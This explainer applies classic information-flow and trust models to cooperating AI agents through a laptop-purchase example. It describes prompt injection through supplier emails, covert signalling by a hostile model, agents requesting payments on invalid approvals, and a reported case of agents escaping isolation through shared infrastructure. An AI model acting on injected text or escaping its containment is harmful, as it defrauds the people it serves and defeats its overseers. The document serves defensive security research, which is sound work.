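# Formal models of trust and information flow in systems of cooperating AI agents

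## Cooperating agents and what can go wrong between them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange data and hand one another tasks. Formal models of trust and information flow describe such a system precisely enough to prove who may learn which data, which data may influence which actions, and who may act on whose authority. Computer scientists began developing most of these models in the 1970s, decades before language models, at first for military and time-shared computers whose users did not all have the same clearance. Researchers now apply them to AI agents because agents that each behave acceptably alone can still cause a security failure together.

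### Agents, messages and principals

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools, keep memory and message other agents. The model only produces text. As *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes, some of that text specifies an operation, such as sending an email or transferring funds, and its parameters. An execution layer carries out the operation and appends the result to what the model reads before its next step. The sequence of calls depends on what the model has read so far, including retrieved documents and other agents' messages, and is not fixed in advance.

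Version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an open standard for agents from different vendors, defines a message as one turn of communication, made up of text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with its own identifier, and it ends when it is completed, cancelled or rejected, or when it fails. A delegated task is one that an agent passes to another agent, usually with some of the authority needed to do it. Agents that follow the protocol can work together without access to each other's memory or tools. Other systems use shared memory, a store that several agents can read from and write to, so a note one agent writes on Monday may affect what another does on Friday.

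Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, used the word "principal" for the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence for "the unit of accountability". For agents, the word needs a slightly broader meaning that covers any party whose data or authority is at stake, whether a person, an organisation or an agent acting for either.

### Forty laptops and a secret ceiling

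Suppose a company wants to buy 40 laptops for at most $60,000, or $1,500 apiece, and keeps that ceiling secret. A coordinator agent runs the purchase. It works with a reader agent, which reads suppliers' emails and web pages; a ledger agent, which stores the ceiling; and a payments agent, which can move money. The supplier negotiates through its own sales agent, which the company did not build and whose internal workings it cannot inspect.

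The company requires that the supplier not learn the ceiling and that no outside text determine which account the company pays. The first requirement is for confidentiality, which means that data reach only those allowed to learn it. The second is for integrity, which means that only sources trusted for a given purpose influence the data or action in question. Saltzer and Schroeder defined integrity violations more narrowly, as the unauthorized modification of stored information, and listed unauthorized denial of use as a third kind of violation. The purchase has no requirement about denial of use, although a sales agent could waste the company's time.

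The words "for a given purpose" matter because outside text may be allowed to influence one decision but not another. A quotation is meant to influence the price. Outside text may also influence which supplier wins the order, and so, indirectly, which account in the company's supplier file receives the money. But once the company has chosen a supplier, it does not allow an email or web page to supply or change the account number.

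Suppose a supplier's email gives new bank details. The reader summarises the email accurately, including the new details. The coordinator, which has agreed a price of $58,400, asks the payments agent to send that sum to the account in the summary. The payments agent confirms that the request comes from the coordinator, which is entitled to make such requests, and pays. Each agent has done its job, but the money has gone to an account specified by text from outside the system.

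The email in this story only stated bank details, so no agent obeyed an order in it. In a cruder version, the email contains an order to whatever AI reads it, and that AI carries it out. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was only meant to read. A filter that looks for embedded orders might catch the cruder version, but it would find none in a plain statement of bank details. Both cases need the same protection, a restriction on where the account number may come from.

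Saltzer and Schroeder called security "a negative kind of requirement" because establishing it means showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. A test run in which the money goes to the right place is little evidence about the runs nobody tried. This is the main reason to state the two properties formally.

### Three meanings of trust

Engineers mean different things when they say that they trust the payments agent, the supplier file and the reader. The payments agent has authority to spend the company's money. The supplier file is a source whose data may drive an action. The coordinator believes the reader is reliable, meaning that it expects the reader's summaries to be accurate. Having one of these kinds of trust doesn't imply having the others. A payments agent with full authority can act on false information. A supplier's web page may state its bank details correctly and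 still be a source that should not determine where the money goes. A sales agent with a perfect delivery record has no authority inside the company.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, give the separation a mathematical form. They describe a system by three structures: a graph of who can deliver messages to whom, a list of the sets of signers whose joint endorsement authorises each protected action, and a graph of who can request which action from which tool. Their example is a $100 expense claim that nobody has in fact approved. An agent may relay a signed approval without being entitled to sign one, and a signer may have no access to the payment tool. For a protected action x they define the authority cut

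κ(x) = min |Q|, taken over all sets Q of signers that the policy accepts for x.

κ is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. It is 1 if any one manager may approve and 2 if two of three must sign. These values hold only if each signer's credentials are independent and unforgeable, and if the honest signers refuse to sign unsupported claims. κ does not measure whether a claim is true. If enough compromised signers sign a false claim, the proof is still valid and the payment goes through.

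The same researchers found that models tend to confuse authority with reliability. In one study, adding an authenticated delegation of authority to a false claim raised the rate at which the executing agent chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 to 38 points for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The rates rose about as much when the claim was true, so the credentials made the models more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones. The experiment presented proof of identity and delegated authority together, so it cannot show which of them caused the increase. A later experiment varied the cues separately and found no uniform effect. A verified identity left Claude's rate at zero and lowered Nemotron's.

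Different formal models address different meanings of trust. Delegation logics and capabilities address whether the payments agent may spend money at the coordinator's request. Delegation logics derive who may act for whom from signed statements, while capabilities are unforgeable tokens that carry a right with them. Information-flow control addresses whether the text of an email may reach the account field, by attaching labels to data and tracking them through the system. Probability and the theory of agreement when some parties may be faulty address questions of belief, such as how much weight to give the reader agent's summary.

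The last question has the least solid basis. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by how far one agent refrains from a costly check on a partner whose record of reliability the experimenters control, and makes no claim about what the model internally represents. For agents from different organisations, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers what a belief in reliability could rest on. A company knows its own agents directly and can rely on a shared agreement for a partner's, but in an open market it has only behaviour to go by, which a counterparty can easily manipulate. The sales agent falls between the last two cases, depending on the contract behind it. Better record-keeping would not settle the matter, because, as *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) points out, information can be authentic and unmodified but still inaccurate.

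### Where the adversary stands

A security claim means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of critical survey), Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish four starting positions for an attacker. These apply to the purchase as follows.

| Position | What the adversary controls | In the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Documents, web pages or services outside the system | Someone edits a web page that the reader will visit |
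| User | An authorised user's access | An employee asks the coordinator to buy from a friend |
| Member agent | One or more participating agents | The supplier's sales agent, or the reader after an injection |
| Infrastructure | Shared components such as the router, the memory store or the monitoring service | An intruder on the server that passes the messages |

The position alone does not determine what an adversary can do, as Yang and colleagues stress, and the threat models of 2026 differ considerably on this. In *Kairos* (2026), a monitor at the boundary of an agent's environment, the attacker knows the whole design and controls any input that has not been declared trusted, but can reach the model only through what the model reads. *Kairos* also distinguishes the person who issues the task from the operator who writes the policy, whom other accounts tend to merge, and assumes that the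 attacker can influence neither. In the company, these would be the buyer and someone in IT.

In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a compromised member agent sees the other agents' identities and advertised abilities, the user's original task, and any intermediate results that reach it. It may send any message, ignore a task or stall. If the company's system worked like that, a compromised reader would see the original instruction, and an instruction that mentioned $60,000 would have revealed the ceiling before any attack began. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) assumes a weaker adversary, a credentialed participant with ordinary privileges who steals nothing and publishes only what its role allows. The sales agent fits that description well. Saltzer and Schroeder had already written that the biggest complication of general-purpose systems is that the intruder may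 be an otherwise legitimate user.

### Why many designs distrust the model altogether

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as a single stream of tokens, whereas a database can keep the text of a query separate from the values a user types in. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, attributes prompt injection to this lack of separation. Developers have tried using delimiters to mark off instructions from data and detecting instructions hidden in the data, but persistent attackers have got past both defenses. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that they always will. A more robust model does make attacks harder, but a guarantee that depends on the model resisting them is hard to state, let alone prove.

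Much of the recent work therefore assumes that the model cannot be trusted. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) defines an untrusted-model property, under which a system is well governed only if an agent cannot exceed its delegated authority even when an attacker controls all of its output. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, a company that sells access control for agents, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the premise is common well beyond vendors. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, assumes that the adversary can control the model's output, including by proposing several actions that each look plausible but do damage together. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes no assumption about the model's reasoning and covers attacks in which an adversary compromises one agent to make another act.

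A second advantage of the assumption is that the same check applies whatever causes the bad behaviour. A request for a forbidden payment is checked in the same way whether it results from an injection, an error or a goal of the model's own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which a threat model limited to hostile web pages would not have covered. OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, got out of their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both companies.

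If the model cannot be relied on, security has to depend on something else. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, proposed the reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what is authorised. It must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that complete analysis and testing can be assured. Anderson assessed a contemporary Honeywell operating system against these requirements. It suspended its memory checks whenever the supervisor program ran, and the supervisor's 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. A language model with billions of parameters falls even further short of the size requirement, which is a good reason not to use a second model as the monitor. For agents, a reference monitor is therefore a component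 outside the model that checks every security-relevant operation and cannot be bypassed.

The monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanism, the policy and the monitor in that set, along with the labels and the machinery that carries them if a design uses information-flow control. *Agent libOS* adds the Python interpreter, the storage backend and the human operator when approving an action. *AGATE* (2026), another runtime defence, does not accept a model's output as evidence that an action has been approved, but it relies on the genuine approval arriving intact and on the software that delivers it.

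Papers differ on which components they trust. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) calls the model an untrusted code generator but lists its weights and the system prompt in the trusted computing base. This is right in one sense, since an attacker who replaces the weights has done serious harm. But if the claim "no outside text chooses the account" depends on the weights, it depends on the model's behaviour, which the untrusted-model assumption was meant to avoid.

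Applied to the purchase, the assumption is severe. Let an attacker write the output of every model in the system. The payments agent will ask to pay the attacker's account, so the integrity property survives only if ordinary code compares the requested account with the supplier file and refuses a mismatch. As for the ceiling, any agent that has read the figure and can send free text to the supplier has to count as having disclosed it. The coordinator talks to the sales agent, so the coordinator must never see the $60,000. It can at most receive a yes or no on a given price, and code, not the ledger's model, has to ensure that nothing more comes through. (Even the yes or no gives something away, particularly if the supplier can prompt the question many times.)

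Zhu and colleagues compared what models request with what a check of this kind lets through. Given invalid proofs of approval, Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The gate at the tool let none of these requests through. As they note, the zero holds by construction, so the request rates are more informative. They show that without the gate, nothing reliable would have stopped the action in about half of the trials. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a pipeline of four agents with different privileges, where authorization outside the models contained a compromised agent even after the judgement of the models upstream had failed.

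The assumption cannot guarantee a good purchase. The theorems in *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, hold even if the models that read the memory behave adversarially. But its threat model excludes mix-ups among values that the user typed or endorsed, which count as failures of usefulness. Likewise, the company's monitor would let a hostile model pay the wrong one of two approved suppliers. It would also allow any harmful action that the policy permits.

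### Does the failure depend on there being several agents?

Many reported multi-agent attacks might work just as well on one agent. If a single agent read the mail and also paid the bills, the email with new bank details would probably fool it, and dividing the work among five agents would not have added to the danger. In a survey published in September 2026, Yang and colleagues mainly try to separate such cases from failures that interaction causes or worsens. The survey covers 197 works, of which 115 were peer reviewed or had at least ten citations. The other 82 are newer and are included mainly to show where the field is heading. Yang and colleagues call every separately addressable participant a principal, so all five agents in the purchase are principals.

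They trace each attack from the adversary's position, through one or more interaction interfaces, to the resulting security failure. There are six interfaces:

- admission, where the supplier's email enters the system;
- message transfer, where the reader's summary reaches the coordinator;
- state propagation, where someone's note of the new account number goes into shared memory and resurfaces in a later purchase;
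- authority transfer and action, where the payments agent pays;
- collective commitment, where agents vote or otherwise settle on a joint decision;
- detection and intervention, where a monitor observes, blocks or repairs any of this.

The fraudulent payment starts with outside content, passes through admission, message transfer and action, and ends in what Yang and colleagues call a transitive authorization failure. They classify control-flow hijacking under the same path, since an attacker's text travels through honest agents to a privileged tool. Each step can pass a local check, so detecting the violation requires tracing the origin of the data and the authority for the action across the whole run.

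Interaction can play one of four roles in the failure. An effect is inherited if it would be largely the same without interaction, as when the lone agent reads the mail and pays. It is interaction-amplified if it could occur without interaction, but interaction makes it spread further, last longer or do more harm, as when shared memory carries the false account number into every later order. A composition-induced effect appears only in combination, as when one agent tells the supplier that the equipment budget is $100,000, another mentions that $40,000 of it has gone on monitors, and the supplier works out that $60,000 is left. A structurally multi-agent effect concerns a property that has no meaning for a single agent, as with collusion between the sales agents of two rival suppliers.

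The type of effect determines which experiment researchers need. To tell an inherited effect from an amplified one, they have to run the attack on a matched single agent as well. For a composition-induced effect, they can test the pieces separately and then together. Yang and colleagues single out one study, on conjunctive prompt attacks, that tested fragments both singly and in combination. Collusion does not allow a single-agent comparison, so researchers must keep the group and vary the relation between its agents, for instance by cutting a communication link.

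Few security evaluations include a comparison that can show whether an attack succeeds because there are several agents. Yang and colleagues audited the 44 works in their corpus whose main contribution is a security evaluation. Of the 21 that examine inherited or amplified effects, six include a run with a single principal. Of the 36 that examine effects with no meaningful single-principal version, 12 make a comparison that isolates the relation under study (the groups overlap, since one work can examine several effects). The remaining works show that an attack succeeds under the conditions tested, but they cannot show that the presence of several agents is the reason. These counts rest on one team's coding of other people's papers, and some works without such a comparison may have had a different aim, but the proportions are lopsided enough that some miscoding would not change the overall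 finding.

The results also cannot be pooled, because the 13 of the 44 that compute an attack success rate count different events over different populations. A rate of 60% in one benchmark may have nothing in common with 60% in another. Twenty record full execution traces, but only one of these reports an explicit graph of which event depended on which. Without that graph, it is difficult to say whether the reader agent's summary or a stale entry in shared memory caused the money to go to the wrong place.

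The most relevant figure for the purchase is that 42 of the 44 evaluations fix the set of participants before the run begins. The other two let agents create a limited number of new ones, under a single administrator. In the company's case, by contrast, the supplier administers the sales agent and can bring in another halfway through the negotiation without asking anyone.

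## Labels that record who may read data and how far to trust it

A label on a piece of data records who may read it and how far to trust its sources. If the $60,000 ceiling and the supplier's email both carry labels, ordinary code can decide whether to allow a message or a payment without interpreting the text. The hard part is choosing the right label for data that an agent has made from other data, such as a summary or a counter-offer. Computer scientists worked out the basic rule for this in the 1970s.

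### The order of labels

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns every item of data a security class. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of anything computed from data of both classes. Information flows from one item to another whenever the first affects the value of the second, so sending a message and adding two numbers both count as flows.

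A system is secure in this model if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids. Denning wanted that to be easy to decide, and derived most of the structure from the requirement that a policy be consistent:

- Data may flow to its own class, since copying a value onto itself does no harm.
- If A may flow to B and B may flow to C, then A may flow to C. Otherwise two permitted copies would achieve what the policy forbids in one.
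- Both A and B may flow to A ⊕ B. A policy that allowed c := a + b but forbade c := a would be pointless, because a program could run the allowed statement with b = 0.
- If A and B may each flow to C, then A ⊕ B may flow to C, because a program could copy both into C and combine them there.

It follows that A ⊕ B is the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both A and B, which mathematicians call their join. If there is also a lowest class for public data, the number of classes is finite, and any two classes that may flow to each other are merged, then the classes form a lattice, a kind of ordered set in which any two classes have a join. Later authors usually write ⊑ for "may flow to" and ⊔ for the join.

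Code can check one operation at a time, because if every operation obeys the relation, so does every sequence of them, however many programs the data passes through. In the fraudulent payment, each agent's local check succeeded because the new account number arrived without any record of its origin. A label that stays with the number provides that record, so a local check at the payments agent is enough to catch the fraud.

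The simplest lattice is a ranked list of levels, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Another kind uses sets of categories. If records may contain medical, financial or criminal information, each of the eight possible combinations is a label, and the join of two labels is their union. Sandhu's 1993 tutorial, *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, describes a lattice based on military practice that combines four levels with eight project categories. This allows 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, but only 21 were in use, so the number of possible labels needn't deter a company.

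Sandhu also points out a reasonable policy that does not fit a lattice. Secret data may flow to a particular program that sanitises it, and the sanitiser's output may flow to the public, but secret data may not flow to the public directly. The code that returns yes or no about the ceiling is such a sanitiser. Systems usually treat these cases as exceptions to the lattice.

Information can flow even when a program copies nothing. If b starts out nonzero and a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0", anyone who reads b afterwards can tell whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow. Similarly, if the coordinator answers only quotations below the ceiling, a supplier that gets no answer can infer that its quotation was not below the ceiling.

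### Secrets and contamination

Three years before Denning's paper, Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, had published the first results of a general model of a computer system, with precise notions of "security" and "compromise". Many versions of their model now exist. In Sandhu's simplified wording it has two rules about a running program s and an object o, such as a file, with λ standing for the secrecy level of each:

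s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o)

s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o)

The rule on writing stops a program working at the secret level from writing an unclassified file. It guards against Trojan horses, which are programs that do something else besides their job. Sandhu imagines a man who is allowed to read a colleague's private file and opens it in a text editor that a third person gave him. The editor quietly makes a copy that the third person can read. An ordinary permission list cannot prevent this, because the man is allowed to read the file and to create new ones. Under the rule on writing, the copy must be at least as secret as the original, so the third person cannot read it.

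Sandhu applies the rule on writing to programs, not people, because organisations trust cleared staff not to put secrets in public documents. An AI agent may do a clerk's work, but it counts as a program under this rule because, after a prompt injection, it pursues someone else's goals while appearing to do its job, as a compromised text editor does.

Under the secrecy rules an unclassified program may write to a secret file, and so may damage it. Biba addressed this in 1977 with rules for integrity that reverse the inequalities. With ω for the integrity level:

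s may read o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o)

s may write o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o)

Low-integrity information can then never reach a high-integrity object. In the purchase, the reader agent handles strangers' emails and works at low integrity, so it may not write to the supplier file. The payments agent works at high integrity and may not read the emails.

Sandhu shows that the two models are mathematically the same, since turning one lattice upside down gives the other. But a system that needs both cannot use one level for both purposes, because a program could then read and write only at its own level, and nothing would flow between levels. The usual solution is to give each item two independent labels and treat the pair as a single label in a larger lattice, called the product. Public, trusted data is at the bottom of the product because it may go anywhere, and secret, untrusted data is at the top.

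Under these rules, a program has a fixed level, and the monitor blocks any read that would break the rules. Denning describes some systems of the same period that instead allowed the read and raised the program's label to match what it had read. This suits agents better because nobody knows in advance what an agent will need to read.

### The ceiling, an email and a web page

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, the description of a monitor for agents' tool calls, use a product label with two parts, (R, t). R is the set of principals who may read the data, and t is a position on a scale of trust. Data combined from two sources gets the label

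(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

Only those who may read both sources may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the worse of the two. (Kravchenko and colleagues draw the lattice the other way up and call this operation a meet, but the formula is the same.)

In the purchase example, the possible readers are the company C, the supplier S and the general public P, and there are two levels of trust. Suppose the coordinator reads the ceiling itself, against the advice of the previous section. A message may go to the supplier if its reader set includes S, and a value may fill the account field if it is trusted.

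| The coordinator reads | Label of that item | Label of everything read so far | May it write to the supplier? | May it supply the account number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction to buy 40 laptops | ({C, S}, trusted) | ({C, S}, trusted) | Yes | Yes |
| A web page of laptop reviews | ({C, S, P}, untrusted) | ({C, S}, untrusted) | Yes | No |
| The supplier's email | ({C, S}, untrusted) | ({C, S}, untrusted) | Yes | No |
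| The ceiling | ({C}, trusted) | ({C}, untrusted) | No | No |

Once the coordinator has read the web page, it can no longer supply an account number, and once it has read the ceiling, it can no longer negotiate. After reading all four items it can do neither. As before, the conclusion is that the coordinator must not see the $60,000, but now anyone can reach it by calculation.

The rule would also block the legitimate payment if it were applied strictly, because outside quotations influence the choice of supplier, which in turn influences the account field through an implicit flow. The company has to make a deliberate exception by endorsing the choice of supplier.

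### Why a language model is a hard case

An ordinary program's code shows which data each value depends on. In d := a + b × c, the value of d depends only on a, b and c, so a compiler can give d the join of their labels. A language model has no such code to inspect, and any token in its context (the text it has read so far) may influence any token it produces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating these influences inside a model as an open research problem.

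The safe rule is therefore to assume that everything mattered. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe it as the default for agents: the output of a model takes the join of the labels of all its inputs. For a context of items x₁ to xₙ,

label(output) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ).

If the coordinator has read the ceiling and then writes "Thank you for your quotation", the label on that sentence lets only the company read it. A person could find no trace of the ceiling in the sentence, but a hostile model could be using "thank you" as a prearranged code for a ceiling above $55,000. The same label covers the model's decision to call a tool, since that decision also depends on the context.

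In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000), Myers and Liskov considered controlling implicit flows by treating a program as permanently tainted once it had looked at a secret. They rejected this rule as apparently too restrictive to be practical and instead had a compiler analyse the program's branches, an option that isn't available with language models.

A less strict approach estimates which inputs actually influenced an output and counts only the labels of those inputs. Kravchenko and colleagues mention it as complementary to their own. It makes the labels more useful, but any guarantee depends on the estimate being right, even for inputs an attacker has designed to make it wrong.

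Myers and Liskov observed that code can damage the integrity of data without reading anything suspicious, since a routine that is supposed to add two numbers may compute something else. They therefore gave each function its own integrity label, which counts towards the label of every result. A language model as untrusted as the previous section assumed would then produce only untrusted output, whatever it had read. Kolluri and colleagues avoid this problem by trusting the planning model, the user and the tools, and treating only outside data as hostile. On that assumption, "trusted" in the table above means only that no outside text had any influence. The model may still have made a mistake, so the company needs ordinary code to compare the account with the supplier file.

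### Label creep over six messages

Label creep is the build-up of restrictions on data as agents combine it with other data, until they can do little with it. It is especially likely when agents share a history, since each reads what all the others have written. Suppose six parties might receive messages about the purchase: the company's purchasing, finance, IT and legal departments, the supplier, and a courier. Several agents take turns writing to a shared transcript, and each reads all of it before writing.

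| Message | Who could read it, going by its own source | Who may read it once the history counts | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The coordinator announces an order for 40 laptops | All six | All six | Trusted |
| 2. The reader summarises the quotation | All but the courier | Five | Untrusted |
| 3. An IT agent lists the security settings | The four departments | Four | Untrusted |
| 4. The ledger agent gives the remaining budget | Purchasing and finance | Two | Untrusted |
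| 5. A legal agent comments on the warranty | Purchasing and legal | Purchasing | Untrusted |
| 6. The coordinator asks the courier to deliver on Tuesday | All six | Purchasing | Untrusted |

The courier never gets message 6, although that message uses only the announcement in message 1. If the coordinator had written it second, the courier could have received it. Even more strangely, the legal department is not allowed to read its own agent's comment in message 5. If that agent had relied on advice meant for the legal department alone, the reader sets would have had no members in common, and nobody could have read message 6.

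Read access and trust decline quickly as a history grows, even when individual restrictions are mild. If each item independently allows a given party with probability p, the probability that the party may read the output after n items is pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and 20 items, this is about 12%. If 95% of items are trusted, a history of 20 is wholly trusted only about 36% of the time. The decline is slower in practice because real restrictions are not independent. For example, documents from one department tend to exclude the same people.

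Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a label in a finite lattice of this kind can become stricter only finitely many times. With six readers and two levels of trust, the limit is seven. This result is of limited use, because the label may end up so strict that nobody is allowed to read the data.

The obvious remedy is to share less. If the coordinator had sent each agent only what it needed, the delivery request would have kept its six permitted readers. Some agent designs go further and separate the model that plans from the model that reads outside text. Sandhu describes an older version of the same idea, in which a person with secret clearance logs in again at the unclassified level to write an unclassified document. Similarly, a new agent that has not read the ceiling can write to the supplier, as long as the old agent passes it nothing that carries the ceiling's label.

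When agents share memory, the history of a piece of data can span more than one conversation. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice that an agent retrieves on Monday and pays on Tuesday. If the agent stores the invoice's account number without its label, a number supplied by an attacker looks like the company's own data on Tuesday. Girrens and Wang therefore store the label with the value and restore both together.

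Strict labels reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents that use tools, turning on the label checks lowered the share that Girrens and Wang's system completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version with tasks spread over several requests, it fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks mostly rejected plans that passed outside data to an action requiring trusted data. Many legitimate tasks consist of that, such as paying the amount stated on an invoice, and rearranging histories would not make them comply. Creep through the planner's history was not the main cause of the drop, because their planner never sees what the tools return.

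### When buyer and supplier both own the data

So far the company has set every label. But the supplier has its own secrets, such as the lowest price it would accept, and no reason to let the company decide who may learn them. In earlier systems, code that everyone trusted relaxed the labels. Myers and Liskov noted that two parties who distrust each other have no code that both trust, and may not even agree on how secret an item is.

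In their decentralized label model a label is a set of policies, each with an owner and a list of readers. They write {o₁: r₁, r₂; o₂: r₂, r₃} for a label with two policies, in which o₁ allows r₁ and r₂ to read the data and o₂ allows r₂ and r₃. A principal may read the data only if every policy allows it, so here only r₂ may. The principals who pass all the policies are the effective readers:

effective readers of L = ⋂ R(I), taken over all policies I in L.

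R(I) contains the readers that policy I lists, plus anyone entitled to act for one of them. The join of two labels is the union of their policies.

Suppose that the supplier would go as low as $55,200 for the 40 laptops, and that the two sides want to know whether a deal is possible without showing each other their limits. A matching program compares the figures. The ceiling has the label {Buyer: Buyer} and the supplier's minimum has {Supplier: Supplier}, so the answer, "yes", has the label

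{Buyer: Buyer; Supplier: Supplier}.

The two policies have no reader in common, so neither party may see the answer. Each owner can relax only its own policy. If the buyer adds the supplier to its list, the label becomes {Buyer: Buyer, Supplier; Supplier: Supplier}, and the supplier becomes the only effective reader. The buyer still can't read the answer until the supplier adds the buyer to its own list. Neither side would want to go first, so a sensible matching program would have authority from both and relax both policies at once.

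A flat set of readers, like R in the product label, could not support this. Once the two sets had been reduced to their intersection, nobody could tell which owner had imposed which restriction, and so nobody could undo just one of them. For the same reason, Myers and Liskov's rule for safe relabelling compares the policies one by one. L₁ ⊑ L₂ holds if, for every policy I in L₁, there is a policy J in L₂ whose owner is the owner of I or may act for it, and which admits no reader that I excludes. Code that runs with the authority of certain principals has more freedom. It may change L₁ to L₂ whenever

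L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A,

where L_A contains, for each of those principals, a policy that allows no readers. These policies are strict enough to cover anything the principals themselves have imposed, so L₂ has to preserve only the policies of everyone else.

Giving an agent this sort of authority is dangerous. In the basic model, an agent that may act for the company has all of the company's powers, including the power to relax every policy the company owns. Myers and Liskov advise giving authority only to the small routine that makes the final release and running the rest of the program with none. In the purchase, this routine should be ordinary code, and the coordinator's model should have no authority over labels.

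Integrity policies have the same form, with writers in place of readers. With the policy {Company: Company, Supplier}, the company guarantees that only it and the supplier have influenced the value. Such policies can distinguish the supplier's quotation from a stranger's web page, whereas a two-level scale treats both as untrusted. The company can require {Company: Company, Supplier} for the price field and {Company: Company} for the account field. The supplier's email may then set the price but not the account, and the web page may set neither.

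Disjunction-category labels, a design from 2011, do without separate owners and write each half of a label as a logical formula over principals. For secrecy, "Buyer ∨ Supplier" means that either may read the data, and "Buyer ∧ Supplier" means that reading it takes the authority of both. For integrity, "Buyer ∨ Supplier" means that either may have influenced it. With S for the secrecy formula and I for the integrity formula, the rules are

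⟨S₁, I₁⟩ ⊑ ⟨S₂, I₂⟩ if S₂ implies S₁ and I₁ implies I₂

⟨S₁, I₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨S₂, I₂⟩ = ⟨S₁ ∧ S₂, I₁ ∨ I₂⟩.

When an agent combines the quotation, labeled Buyer ∨ Supplier, with the ceiling, labeled Buyer, the result has the secrecy formula (Buyer ∨ Supplier) ∧ Buyer, which simplifies to Buyer. The matching program's answer has the formula Buyer ∧ Supplier. If code with the buyer's authority removes Buyer from that formula, Supplier remains, and only the supplier may read the answer, as before.

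These labels are easier to check, because each check only tests whether one formula implies another, but they are less expressive. The label {Buyer: Buyer, Supplier} lets the supplier read a document but not pass it on, whereas Buyer ∨ Supplier lets code with the supplier's authority release it to anyone. How much this matters depends on whether the buyer can hold the supplier to the stricter policy once the document has left the company.

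### Labels that leave the machine

On a single machine, one monitor can observe every flow. When a message goes to another machine, its label is extra data that the software there may respect or ignore. Myers and Liskov warn that data can lose its label even between two machines that both enforce labels. This happens if a secret goes out over one connection and comes back over another that the receiving machine treats as public. They also concede that no owner can expect confidentiality when its unencrypted data sits on a computer it does not trust, so the matching program must run on a machine that both buyer and supplier trust.

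Encryption protects labelled data in transit. In *A Cryptographic Decentralized Label Model*, Vaughan and Zdancewic (2007) encrypt data with public-key cryptography so that its label determines which keys can decrypt it. They prove that an attacker without those keys cannot learn the contents. The proof cannot cover what a rightful key holder does with the data after decrypting it.

Two later systems dealt with computation on remote machines. DStar, from 2008, works at the operating-system level. Each machine runs a program called an exporter, which sends and receives labelled messages. Labels consist of categories whose names contain a public key, so no central authority has to issue them. The owner of a category signs certificates stating which exporters may handle its data, and an exporter sends the data only to machines with the right certificates. An intruder who takes over one machine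 gains only the data whose owners had trusted that machine.

Fabric, from 2009, does something similar in a programming language that extends Jif, the version of Java that Myers and Liskov built around their labels. Machines are principals in Fabric, so an owner's policy also determines which machines may store an object or compute with it. Fabric aims to make a principal's security depend only on machines that the principal has chosen to trust.

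Both systems still require trust, but they make it explicit. The sender trusts the receiver to enforce the confidentiality part of a label, while the receiver trusts the sender to have set the integrity part correctly. When the company sends the supplier a document that only the two of them may read, the supplier's machine has to keep the label attached, apply it to everything derived from the document, and refuse other readers. If the supplier's machine marks a file as free of outside influence, the company has to trust that claim. A signature would prove who made the claim, but not that the supplier's machine tracked its data correctly.

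The supplier's sales agent may well ignore labels. The company should then send it only data that the supplier is free to use as it likes, because any further restriction would have to come from their contract. The company should treat the agent's replies as untrusted and at least as secret as everything it has sent. This prevents data from losing its secrecy label by going to the supplier and back, a risk that Myers and Liskov warned about. An agent that ignores labels also has no way to keep two customers' data apart, so a prudent buyer will assume that a reply to one customer may draw on messages from another.

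Data from inside the company may also arrive without a label, from tools that nobody has annotated yet. Kravchenko and colleagues mark such data as unknown, without placing it on the scale of trust, and let agents work with it until a check needs the missing label. An approved procedure must then supply one, within a limit fixed in advance, or the check fails.

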